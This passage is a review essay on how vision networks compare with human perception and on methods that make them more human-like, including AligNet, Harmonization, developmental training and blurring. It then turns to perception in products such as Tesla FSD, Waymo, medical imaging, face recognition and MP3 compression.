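where δ is the change to the image, *f* is the network and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. For the networks in this study, ε was 4 levels out of 255. Adversarial training therefore discourages a network from relying on faint camera traces, which a small change can erase. But suppose that the pets in its training photographs usually sit on sofas and the wild animals usually stand on grass. Turning a sofa into grass takes far more than four levels per value, so the network could rely entirely on the background and still be robust. It would then call a lion on a sofa a pet.

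This result is compatible with that of Gaziv and colleagues. They altered photographs so that one robust network would assign them to a different category, and people often agreed with the new category. Reznik and colleagues looked for images on which two robust networks disagree, and neither network reliably predicted people's judgments of those images. They tested only networks trained with a separate limit on the change to each pixel value, so other kinds of robustness training might give different results.

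### Are the images too strange to matter?

People rarely see images like these outside a laboratory, so disagreement about them may be weak evidence about everyday perception. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) argues more broadly for natural tasks, partly because very different processes can produce the same behaviour in an oversimplified task. Golan and colleagues agree that models must be tested on natural images, but argue that this isn't enough. A flexible network trained on photographs can predict how people will label similar photographs even if it uses different cues.

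The objection is right that these results can't be used to estimate how often a robust network would misjudge an ordinary photograph, because Reznik and colleagues selected their images from thousands of searches for disagreement. But researchers can still use strange images to learn which cues a network relies on. Those cues matter whenever things appear in unfamiliar combinations, as in a real photograph of a lion on a sofa. Attackers can also create adversarial images, however rare they are in nature.

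Researchers can search a network for its worst failures but can't do the same with a person. Each of us might have metamers that look like noise to everyone else. Feather and colleagues doubt that such quirks are inevitable, because changes in training and design removed some of them from networks. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) offers a partial way to study differences between people. It uses images on the border between two of a network's categories, in the hope that people will disagree about them.

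Until researchers can target individual people, comparisons with untargeted networks are the fairest available. In the November study, the gap on this comparison between agreement among people and agreement between people and networks is 14 percentage points. Even this comparison may be somewhat unfair to the networks, because images chosen to divide four robust classifiers are probably also difficult for others trained similarly.

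## Attempts to train human-like perception into machines

Engineers developed adversarial training to resist attacks, and any resemblance to human perception was a side effect. Other researchers have tried to make networks more human-like on purpose. Some train them on people's judgements of which things are alike, or on the parts of a picture that people consider important. Others change the pictures a network learns from or the task it learns. A network can improve on the measure its designers targeted but change little otherwise, so its results on other measures and its remaining accuracy also matter.

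### Teaching networks which things belong together

Most people shown pictures of a fox, a starfish and a cat pick the starfish as the odd one out. According to *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), most vision networks pick the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture. Networks tend to place similar dog breeds close together but do worse with broad relations, such as dogs and fish both being animals. One network placed lizards near plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

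*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) introduced AligNet, a method to correct this. The researchers started from THINGS, a collection of millions of human odd-one-out choices. These choices covered only 1,854 pictures, one for each kind of object, and a large network trained directly on so few would soon memorise them and lose much of what it had already learned. The researchers therefore worked in three steps.

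1. They fitted a "teacher" to the human choices. The teacher was a large encoder, SigLIP-So400m, whose own weights stayed fixed. The researchers trained only an adapter, which turns each representation *x* into *Wx* + *b*. If *S*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of two adapted representations, the probability that pictures *i* and *j* belong together, leaving *k* as the odd one out, is

   exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) / [exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*S*ᵢₖ) + exp(*S*ⱼₖ)].

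A "teacher" network learned to predict which of three pictures people would pick as the odd one out, using the similarity between each pair. If the similarities are 2 for fox and cat, 1 for fox and starfish, and 0 for cat and starfish, the starfish is the odd one out with a probability of 67%. Training matched these probabilities to estimates of how people's choices would divide, so the teacher also learned where people are unsure. The researchers then grouped the ImageNet photographs into clusters and drew 10 million sets of three, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher gave its three probabilities for each set, and other networks, the "students", learned to reproduce them. All the students' weights could change, but a penalty discouraged large changes.

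The adapter raised the teacher's agreement with human choices on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%, where guessing gives 33.3% and the human ceiling is 66.7%. To test the students on new judgements, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected odd-one-out choices from 473 people. The table shows results for one student, a vision transformer first trained on ImageNet's labels. As a control, they trained the same network using the teacher without its adapter, and so without human judgements.

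| Test | Before | Teacher without human judgements | AligNet | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 34.9% | 47.5% | 60.5% | 66.7% |
| Three different categories | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% | 61.9% |
| Three pictures from one category | 46.0% | 57.0% | 60.0% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 88.7% | 91.7% | 94.0% | 89.2% |

As with AdaptiveNN's fixations, scores above the ceiling mean only that the students match the majority more often than a typical person does. Their uncertainty also became more human-like. For pictures from three different categories, the correlation between the students' uncertainty and how long people took to choose rose from near zero to roughly 0.4–0.5 after AligNet.

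About half of this student's gain on THINGS came from what the teacher had already learned, but the share varies between networks. DINOv2 became slightly less human-like when it learned from the teacher without the adapter (51.2% to 49.5%) but reached 62.1% with AligNet, so its whole gain depended on the human judgements.

AligNet also improved performance on ordinary tasks. When classifiers had only one example of each category to learn from, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and image collection, and DINOv2's accuracy at identifying pet breeds rose 2.7-fold. Every network also improved on tests where the training and test examples differed in kind, such as learning to recognise dogs from Dalmatians and being tested on poodles. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks often misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. But the SigLIP students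 got slightly worse at recognising corrupted pictures and artistic renderings.

Lampinen and Greff present these results as evidence that aligning vision models more closely with humans improves them. The control weakens this claim, because most of the improvement in learning from one example also appeared when the teacher had no human judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge this and found that the human data added a small but consistent further gain. The benefit may also depend on the task. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) notes that training on human similarity judgements helps networks find related images but can make them worse at telling categories apart.

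### Similarity that depends on context

AligNet gives each pair of pictures a single similarity, whereas people regroup things to suit their purpose, as in Robbins's example of the coffee mug. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) let an additional picture, the context, change the similarities. In one example, the task is to pick the odd one out of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A network without context picks the dog, since the other two are vehicles. When the context is a picture of a deer, people and the new model both pick the canoe.

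The model calculates the similarity of pictures *i* and *j* in context *c* as

*s* = *x*ᵢᵀ *A*_c *x*ⱼ,

where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the pictures' representations and *A*_c is a table of weights that a small network computes from the context picture. A deer can increase the weight of features that animals share and reduce the weight of those that vehicles share.

The researchers compared this model with the original networks and with an adapter that ignores context. The table shows how often each picked the same odd one out as people did, on about 126,000 trials held back from training.

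| Network | Original | Adapter without context | Adapter with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 with AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP with AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| Vision transformer | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| Vision transformer with AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Context improved every network by about 7 to 10 percentage points. It made AligNet almost unnecessary for SigLIP, but the vision transformer trained on labels still needed both.

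Born and colleagues built their test in a way that makes some of this gain inevitable. In the original experiment, people saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. Born and colleagues turned each trial into sets of three, each containing the two chosen pictures and an unchosen one, which they counted as the odd one out. They used the central picture as the context. The right answer is therefore the picture least like the context, and a model that never receives the context lacks the information that determined people's choices. If *A*_c were *cc*ᵀ, where *c* is the context's representation, the similarity would become (*x*ᵢ·*c*)(*x*ⱼ·*c*). The model could then do well by finding the two pictures closest to the context, without reorganising its categories. Born and colleagues accept that their method assumes the two chosen pictures are more like each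 other than like the rest, which participants were never asked to judge. They tested only how well the model predicts human choices, so the effect on recognising objects is unknown.

### Human evidence about where to look

Similarity judgements don't show which parts of a picture people use. Linsley and colleagues studied this with ClickMe, a game in which players teach a virtual student to recognise an object by highlighting the parts of a photograph that identify it. They gathered maps of the highlighted regions for a large part of ImageNet. Different players highlighted similar regions, and these regions helped people recognise objects more than regions that were only visually striking.

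To get an equivalent map for a network, the researchers calculated how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the network's decision. They correlated the human and network maps for each picture. The best match came from an adversarially trained version of ResNet-50, which captured about half of the variance in the human maps. The match fell steeply among more accurate networks. Some of these networks relied on background textures, watermarks or written labels in the picture, so they do well on ImageNet partly by using cues that people consider irrelevant.

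Adversarial training may have had an advantage in this comparison, because it directly controls how a network responds to small pixel changes, which is what the network's map measures. The human maps record what people consider important when they have time to teach, which may differ from what they use when they glance at an image.

A method called Harmonization adds the comparison to training. In outline, the network learns to minimise

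classification error + λ × (difference between its map and the human map),

where λ sets how much the maps count. A network that recognises a mug from the table beneath it would incur a penalty even if its answer were right.

Harmonized networks base their decisions on more human-like image regions, as they are trained to do. They also respond to adversarial attacks in a more human-like way and better predict the responses of IT neurons, although the training targets neither. The improvement in predicting neurons is notable because larger and more accurate networks have stopped getting better at this. The method requires people to mark a great many pictures, but it doesn't seem to reduce accuracy, since *Capability ≠ Interpretability* cites evidence that matching human importance maps improves object recognition.

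### Giving a network an infant's eyesight

Babies begin with blurred vision and little sensitivity to contrast or colour, whereas networks usually train on sharp pictures from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025), Lu, Thorat and colleagues tested whether this difference contributes to networks' reliance on texture. Their "developmental visual diet" degrades the training pictures to imitate human vision from birth to age 25. Each pass through the pictures represents one, two or four months of life, depending on the version.

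The diet changes three things. It blurs each picture by

σ = 4 × (20/600) × *w* / (100 × *x*),

where σ is the width of the blur in pixels, *w* is the width of the picture and *x* is visual acuity. For a picture 224 pixels wide, a very poor acuity of 20/600 gives a blur of about 9 pixels, and normal adult acuity of 20/20 gives 0.3. The diet also mixes each picture with a grey version of itself, and the share of colour grows from nothing at birth to 100% in adulthood. Finally, it breaks the picture down into wave-like patterns, from broad to fine, and deletes those too faint for someone of that age to see.

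Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 1.5 million pictures and tested it on sharp ones. With ordinary training, its shape bias was 0.34 and its accuracy was 63.0%. A version of the training diet tuned for accuracy raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. A balanced version raised shape bias to 0.83, but accuracy was 4.3 percentage points lower than with ordinary training. The version that most favoured shape reached 0.90, compared with about 0.96 for adults. A network can therefore become much more responsive to shape without losing accuracy, but approaching the human level reduces its accuracy.

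Earlier researchers had mostly tried blur, which turned out to matter less than contrast. In a further experiment, imitating only the development of acuity raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.41, while imitating only that of contrast sensitivity raised it to 0.73. All three changes together raised it to 0.85. Lu and colleagues suggest that the strongest patterns in a picture mostly carry the overall structure of objects, while faint ones mostly carry texture, even when both are coarse. Shape bias was lower when the researchers shuffled the simulated ages, so that the network received the same kinds of degraded pictures in random order.

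These scores come from the kind of shape-against-texture images that Kim and colleagues criticised, but a different test supports the result. It uses 6,874 pictures of natural scenes whose elements form a hidden shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 8.7% of them, compared with 36.2% for the network trained on the version of the diet that most favoured shape. Training on pictures with substituted textures, which also produces a high shape bias, gave only 14.3%. Lu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o (15.2%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (21.2%), which newer commercial models have since replaced. The diet therefore improved more than the shape-bias score, although the network still missed most of the hidden shapes.

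The diet also made networks more robust. On pictures with severe noise, blur or bad weather, they were about twice as accurate as ordinarily trained networks. Under one strong adversarial attack, their accuracy was 39%, compared with 11% for the others. The gains on blurred pictures are unsurprising because the networks had trained on such pictures, but they had not trained on noise or attacks. Adversarially trained networks did well against attacks like those in their training, but they did worse than the diet-trained networks on random noise and took more than four times as long to train.

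### Blurring the test pictures instead

Blur has a much larger effect when researchers apply it to the test pictures. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) examines why Imagen, an image generator adapted to classify pictures, made more human-like errors than any earlier model on the distorted pictures from Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 study. Learning to generate images, or learning from noisy ones, may make a network see more as people do. The effect could also come from Imagen shrinking every picture to 64 by 64 pixels. This is a form of low-pass filtering, which removes fine detail and keeps the coarser patterns.

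Wolff and colleagues shrank or blurred the test pictures they gave OpenCLIP, a network that matches images with text. They didn't retrain the network.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, shrunken pictures | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
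| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |

Shrinking the pictures made OpenCLIP's errors more human-like than Imagen's, so generative training is not needed to explain Imagen's score, though it might still contribute. Blurring also helped almost every other network the researchers tried. A standard ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.80 when given blurred pictures, slightly more than the 0.78 other researchers achieved by retraining a similar network with noise.

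This is probably because the people in these experiments couldn't see the fine detail either. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of noise. Vision scientists have measured how sensitive people are to coarse and fine patterns in such brief displays, and the blur that worked best for OpenCLIP closely matches their results. Filtering the pictures to match this measured sensitivity gave an error consistency of 0.365, almost the same as the best blur. Earlier comparisons had in effect given networks more detail than people could see, so some of the gap came from the input rather than from how networks process it.

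Blurring also reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy to the human level. A difference in accuracy limits how high error consistency can be, but removing that difference probably explains little of the gain. With overall accuracies of 72% for humans and 78% for the original network, the limit is about 0.84, far above the network's original score of 0.28, though it could be lower for particular distortions.

Wolff and colleagues suggest that retraining networks on blurred pictures may be unnecessary if the goal is human-like errors. It might even be counterproductive, because a network that has learned to cope with blur will make different mistakes on blurred pictures. Their result also helps explain why blur did so little in the developmental diet. A network trained on blurred pictures can still use texture when the pictures are sharp, while blurring the test pictures removes the texture. Permanently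 blurred input is a poor engineering solution, though, because the machine could no longer read small print. A network trained on the developmental diet can still use sharp pictures.

### Mixing classification with generation

Imagen differs from most classifiers in its size, design and training data as well as its purpose, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of generative training. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept everything else the same. They used a network that gives picture *x* a score *f*(*x*, *y*) for each label *y*. Training it to classify makes exp *f*(*x*, *y*) for the right label a larger share of the total,

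Σ exp *f*(*x*, *y*), summed over all labels.

The total itself can measure how plausible the picture is. Training the network to generate raises the total for real pictures and lowers it for artificial ones that the network produces. The researchers trained 11 versions to maximise

(1 − α) × classification + α × generation,

after scaling the two parts to have similar influence. At α = 0 the network only learns to classify, and at α = 1 it only learns to generate.

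A mixture did best on all six comparisons with people. The best α was 0.3 for matching the ClickMe maps, 0.8 for predicting how people's labels divide on ambiguous pictures, and about 0.5 or 0.6 for the other four. One of those four tested how glossy a surface looks. An earlier study had found that a generative network predicted people's judgements of gloss better than a classifier did. When the two networks had the same design, the pure classifier beat the pure generator and an even mixture beat both, so the earlier result probably reflected differences between the networks' designs.

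The pure generator unsurprisingly did badly on tests that involve naming objects, since it never learned their names. But some generative training made a classifier more human-like on every test, though no single mixture was best on all of them. The gains were modest compared with those from blurring. The best mixtures had a shape bias of about 0.7, and their error consistency was below Imagen's. This kind of training is also slow and hard to keep stable, and too much emphasis on generation makes the network worse at telling categories apart.

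Chang Ortega and colleagues increased shape bias further without retraining the network, by first adjusting each test picture in the direction the network scored as more plausible. This worked when α was at least 0.3. The adjustment weakened fine texture but preserved overall shape, so it may have helped for much the same reason as blurring.

### Training on brain recordings

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes training large models on brain recordings as well as on records of behaviour such as labels, clicks and similarity judgements. Donoso argues that behaviour reflects only part of people's brain activity, so if recordings capture some of the rest, a model could learn things from them that it can't learn from behaviour. Donoso also suggests that networks' perception is fragile partly because labels and captions describe pictures only superficially.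 Because recordings are scarce and expensive, Donoso would reserve them for the most valuable stages of training, such as the kind of reinforcement learning that now relies on people's ratings.

The paper is theoretical, and its author works for a neurotechnology company. The strategy depends on today's noisy recordings containing useful information that cheaper data lack. Earlier experiments have used brain recordings to help train image classifiers. But in Gokce and colleagues' study, further training on recordings barely raised a network's brain score and slightly reduced its accuracy at recognising objects. That result may reflect a shortage of data more than a flaw in the idea.

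Networks can also become more brain-like without training on brain data. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) reports that adversarially trained versions of CLIP matched people's fMRI responses better than standard versions did, and made it easier to identify which picture a person had seen.

Brain recordings may be more useful for modelling individuals. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) starts with networks that predict the brain responses of eight particular people. It then fine-tunes each network so that its predicted responses are more alike for pictures that people judge to be more similar. The judgements can be those of a typical person or of the individual being modelled. A fixed copy of the original network limits how far the predictions can drift from the recorded brain activity.

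### Which parts are trainable, and at what price

The way a network arranges broad categories is the easiest part to change. A few million human choices about 1,854 pictures were enough to reorganise several kinds of network, most of which also became better at other tasks. But people's choices can't replace ordinary visual training. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained one network from scratch on AligNet's labels alone. It matched people's odd-one-out choices almost as well as the other students did, but after learning from one example of each ImageNet category, it was only about 27% accurate, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size.

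A model that becomes more human-like in one respect also may not improve in others. AligNet barely changed how networks compared small distorted patches of an image, and one network got worse at part of that test. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 118 vision models in which the more human-aligned models tended to resist adversarial attacks better, but the relationship depended on how the researchers measured alignment.

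A machine can't share people's mistakes without losing accuracy. Wolff and colleagues calculated that, on their set of pictures, the highest error consistency any machine could reach is 0.674, and a machine that reached it would be right on only 67% of the pictures. But a network can have human-like categories and rely on the parts of an object that people use, and still give the right answer.

None of these methods teaches a network to drop a detail once the task no longer requires it, as people did with the bricks' height in Triesch and colleagues' experiment. Born and colleagues' model comes closest, because it adjusts each feature's weight to suit the context. But it takes the context from a picture someone else has chosen, whereas a person making tea has to work out from the task what matters next.

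## Perception in deployed products

Companies usually care less about whether a product perceives as people do than about whether it prevents crashes or finds tumours. Their engineers copy human perception only where that helps, and have made different choices in driving, medical imaging, face recognition and audio compression.

### The argument from human eyes

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while a human driver remains responsible. It relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, and Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the two reasons that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, gave at the time. He argued that "Humans drive with eyes & biological neural nets", so cameras and artificial networks should suffice. He also said that cameras had become so good that adding radar made the combined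 signal noisier.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses more kinds of sensor. Its sixth-generation car has 13 cameras, 6 radars and 4 lidars. A lidar sends out laser pulses and measures the time *t* that each takes to return. With *c* as the speed of light, the distance to the object is

*d* = *ct*/2,

so an echo after 200 billionths of a second puts the object 30 metres away. Radar does the same with radio waves and also measures speed directly. A camera-only system has to infer distance from the picture.

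Musk's argument has some merit because roads are designed for human eyes. Radar cannot read traffic lights, brake lights or painted signs, so every self-driving car needs good cameras. Extra sensors can also contradict the cameras. For example, a metal sign above the road can produce a radar signal like that of a stopped vehicle, and the software then has to choose which sensor to rely on.

The argument shows only that visible light carries enough information for a human brain to drive. A given set of cameras and neural network may extract less of that information, and even a perfect copy of a human driver would crash as often as people do. Tesla's system also copies less of human vision than the argument suggests. Its cameras depend on light, as eyes do, but they watch several directions at once and have no fovea or moving gaze to select what to see in detail.

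### Driving in glare, fog and dust

The US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating how FSD performs in poor visibility since October 2024. In March 2026 it began an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, often the last stage before a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian, and six more incidents that may be related.

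FSD includes software that is meant to detect when the cameras can't see properly and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either missed the poor visibility or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to this software the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to NHTSA, Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla announced a technique called direct photon counting, which it said eliminates the problem of glare.

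In a July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked for the tests behind that claim and the distances at which FSD can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. It also asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only driving. The document's conclusions are not clear from its title.

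A camera-only car could struggle in fog and still match a human driver, since people see badly in fog too. But dazzled drivers usually know it and can slow down or lower the visor, whereas FSD often failed to detect that its view had deteriorated. Radar would make this failure less dangerous because radio waves pass through fog and dust, though it wouldn't enable the cameras to detect when their view is poor. Lidar would help less, since thick fog scatters its light.

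Making the warnings more sensitive has a drawback, because drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. In 2024 Tesla changed the alert for degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA has asked why. Tesla's cars can also brake for no apparent reason, possibly because the system reacts to a hazard that isn't there. But NHTSA ended its investigation into the unexpected braking in July because it had found little danger to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

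### Why crash rates don't isolate perception

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, independently studied an earlier 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

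Tesla reports one crash severe enough to set off an airbag for every 5.1 to 5.7 million miles driven with Full Self-Driving engaged, according to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026). It reports one about every 2.1 million miles for Teslas that people drive themselves with automatic emergency braking and similar features, and estimates one every 699,000 miles for the average American driver.

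| System | Compared with | Crashes counted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo (company figures) | Human drivers in the same areas | With an injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo (IIHS) | Human drivers in the same areas and years | Serious enough to report to police | 68% fewer |
| FSD with a supervising driver (company figures) | Average US driver | With an airbag deployed | 86–88% fewer |
| FSD with a supervising driver (company figures) | Manually driven Teslas with safety features | With an airbag deployed | About 60% fewer |

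These figures can't show whether cameras are enough. Drivers using FSD can intervene before it crashes, so its record reflects both the system's perception and theirs. Waymo's cars have no driver to intervene, but they drive in selected places. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out that Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways and can't fully account for the time of day, and that the areas where Waymo operates get almost no snow. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another objection, that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, so much of Waymo's advantage may come from automatic emergency braking.

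A crash rate would depend on more than perception, even if the cars drove identical routes without human supervisors. Two cars might detect the same cyclist at the same moment, but only the slower one might stop in time. In October 2026 NHTSA began to evaluate a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, with no crashes reported. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers about 1,000 vehicles. If the allegation is true, the cars may have failed to read the signs, or they may have read them and still driven too fast.

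Individual crashes can be just as hard to interpret. In a fatal crash in Texas, a Tesla driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. On October 13, a Tesla drove through a closed stretch of freeway in California and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said that FSD was on and that he was asleep, but Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active. The public often can't check such details. In November, Hill and Parkinson identified three more fatal crashes from partly redacted federal records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026).

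A better test would replay the same recorded drives through one system with and without its lidar and radar data, then count the hazards it detected too late. Tesla's new taxi, the Cybercab, will at least remove one complication, because no one inside can correct its mistakes by taking over the controls. The car, which entered commercial service in Austin on September 3, has no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

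### Medical signals that doctors don't see

Medical images may contain useful information that doctors have not learned to see. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. It estimated a person's age with an average error of 3.3 years. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it would tell which was which about 97% of the time (an AUC of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). Eye doctors had not known that these photographs revealed a patient's sex.

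A network limited to what doctors notice couldn't have made this discovery, but doctors have difficulty checking signals they can't see. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reported that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99. They could often identify it even from cropped or degraded images in which experts saw no sign of race. A diagnostic system might therefore treat patients differently by race without its users noticing.

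Some networks trained to detect disease have learned to recognise the hospital instead. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) combined X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of images were labelled as pneumonia, with X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, where about 1% were. Networks correctly identified which of the two sources an image came from in more than 99.9% of cases.

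Knowing where each image came from would be enough for a respectable score. Zech and colleagues calculated that a system could reach an AUC of 0.861 on the combined collection without looking at anyone's lungs, by giving every Mount Sinai image a 34% chance of pneumonia and every other image a 1% chance. Their own network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana.

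The problem has also affected a product approved for sale in Europe. Dermatologists often mark the skin beside a suspicious mole with a surgical pen. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) photographed the same moles with and without such marks and gave the pictures to a commercial network that detects melanoma. The network flagged 16% of the harmless moles as cancer without the marks and 54% with them.

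Human-like selection of cues would have helped with the pen marks, which a doctor would ignore, but it would have hidden the discovery in the eye photographs. Tests at a single hospital may not distinguish a new sign of disease from a trace left by the scanner, because both predict the right answer at that hospital. Developers need to test on images from other hospitals and scanners, and should keep a signal that still predicts correctly on those images, even if no doctor can see it.

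### Recognising strangers' faces

People are very good at recognising faces they know and much worse with strangers. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues had Australian passport officers compare a person in front of them with a photograph. When the photograph showed someone else, the officers accepted it 14% of the time. A passport gate that perceived faces as humans do would have the same weakness.

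Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) compared people with algorithms in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. The test was to judge whether each of 20 difficult pairs of photographs showed the same person. The median AUC was 0.68 for students, 0.83 for people with an exceptional natural talent for recognizing faces, and 0.93 for professional examiners. The 2015 algorithm matched the median student at 0.68, and the best 2017 algorithm scored 0.96.

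Averaging that algorithm's ratings with those of a single examiner gave a median of 1.0, better than combining two examiners. The test used only 20 pairs, so this doesn't mean the combination never fails. The algorithm helped the examiners partly because its errors differed from theirs, since averaging gains nothing when two observers make the same mistakes with the same confidence.

Some machine errors, though, resemble human ones. Most people find faces from less familiar ethnic groups harder to tell apart. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that many wrongly matched faces from some groups 10 to 100 times as often as faces from others. Many made this error especially often with East Asian faces, but several developed in China did not. Limited exposure to some groups' faces may therefore cause similar errors in people and machines.

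Asking a person to check a face recognition system's answers doesn't always help. When police search a large database, the software returns the strangers who look most like the suspect, and people are most likely to confuse those faces. In a 2015 study of this task, White, Dunn and colleagues found that students and passport officers were wrong more than half the time. Specialist examiners did about 20 percentage points better.

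### A product built around human hearing

Audio compression aims to discard whatever a listener wouldn't hear. A compact disc uses about 1.41 million bits for each second of stereo sound. An MP3 file at a common setting uses 128,000, about one-eleventh as many, and most of the reduction comes from a model of the ear.

The model depends on *masking*, in which one sound makes another inaudible. Suppose a flute plays a tone at 1,000 hertz (80 decibels) while something else hums at 1,100 hertz (45 decibels). The hum would be easy to hear in a silent room. But the two tones stimulate overlapping parts of the inner ear, so the flute might hide anything near 1,100 hertz quieter than about 60 decibels. The encoder can then delete the hum.

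It can also store the flute less precisely. Rounding the signal to fewer bits adds noise, and each bit removed raises that noise by about 6 decibels. The encoder therefore needs roughly

bits per value = (level of the sound − masking threshold) / 6.

If the threshold at the flute's own frequency is also 60 decibels, this gives (80 − 60)/6, or about 3.3, so four bits are enough where a compact disc uses 16. The encoder repeats this calculation for each band of frequencies many times a second. A drumbeat can also mask faint sounds for a tenth of a second or more afterwards.

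In 1990 the engineers James Johnston and Karlheinz Brandenburg demonstrated this at Bell Labs by adding noise to music at about a twentieth of the music's power. Listeners found the noise obvious and annoying when it was spread evenly across frequencies, but could barely hear it when it was shaped to stay under the masking threshold.

Lossy audio compression is designed to discard sounds that people are unlikely to notice, because a person will be listening to the result. This selectivity becomes a problem when someone uses the file for another purpose. An investigator can't recover a background hum that the compression removed, and a sound engineer who turns down a flute may expose noise that the flute had masked.

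The difference between human and machine hearing also creates a security problem. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) used the model of hearing from MP3 compression to place commands under the masking threshold of ordinary recordings. A speech recogniser transcribed the hidden commands in up to 98% of cases, although people noticed little more than slight noise. A later defence, called Dompteur, removes sounds that people can't hear before the recogniser processes them, which forces attackers to use audible ones. A voice assistant loses little by ignoring inaudible sounds, because its users speak audibly.

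### Measuring and selecting

In September 2026 Sminchisescu proposed a way to decide which human abilities machines should match and which they should exceed. He describes people as "poor dense estimators, but strong selective integrators". A person can't state the distance to every point on a street, and no team of people could measure every frame of a large video archive by hand. But someone who sees a ball roll out between parked cars knows to watch for a child.

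In a position paper, Sminchisescu calls machines' advantage at dense measurement real but narrow, and other results support both points. Leading models judged distances better than people in *FlowBench*, but people were still far ahead of every model in Guo and colleagues' test of what scenes imply. Sminchisescu expects the best systems to combine dense measurement with human-like selection, and to draw on radar, lidar, heat sensors and many viewpoints at once.

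People don't always integrate information well, either. In *FlowBench*, they often failed to update a scene after a movement they had to imagine, though they may do better when they watch the movement happen.

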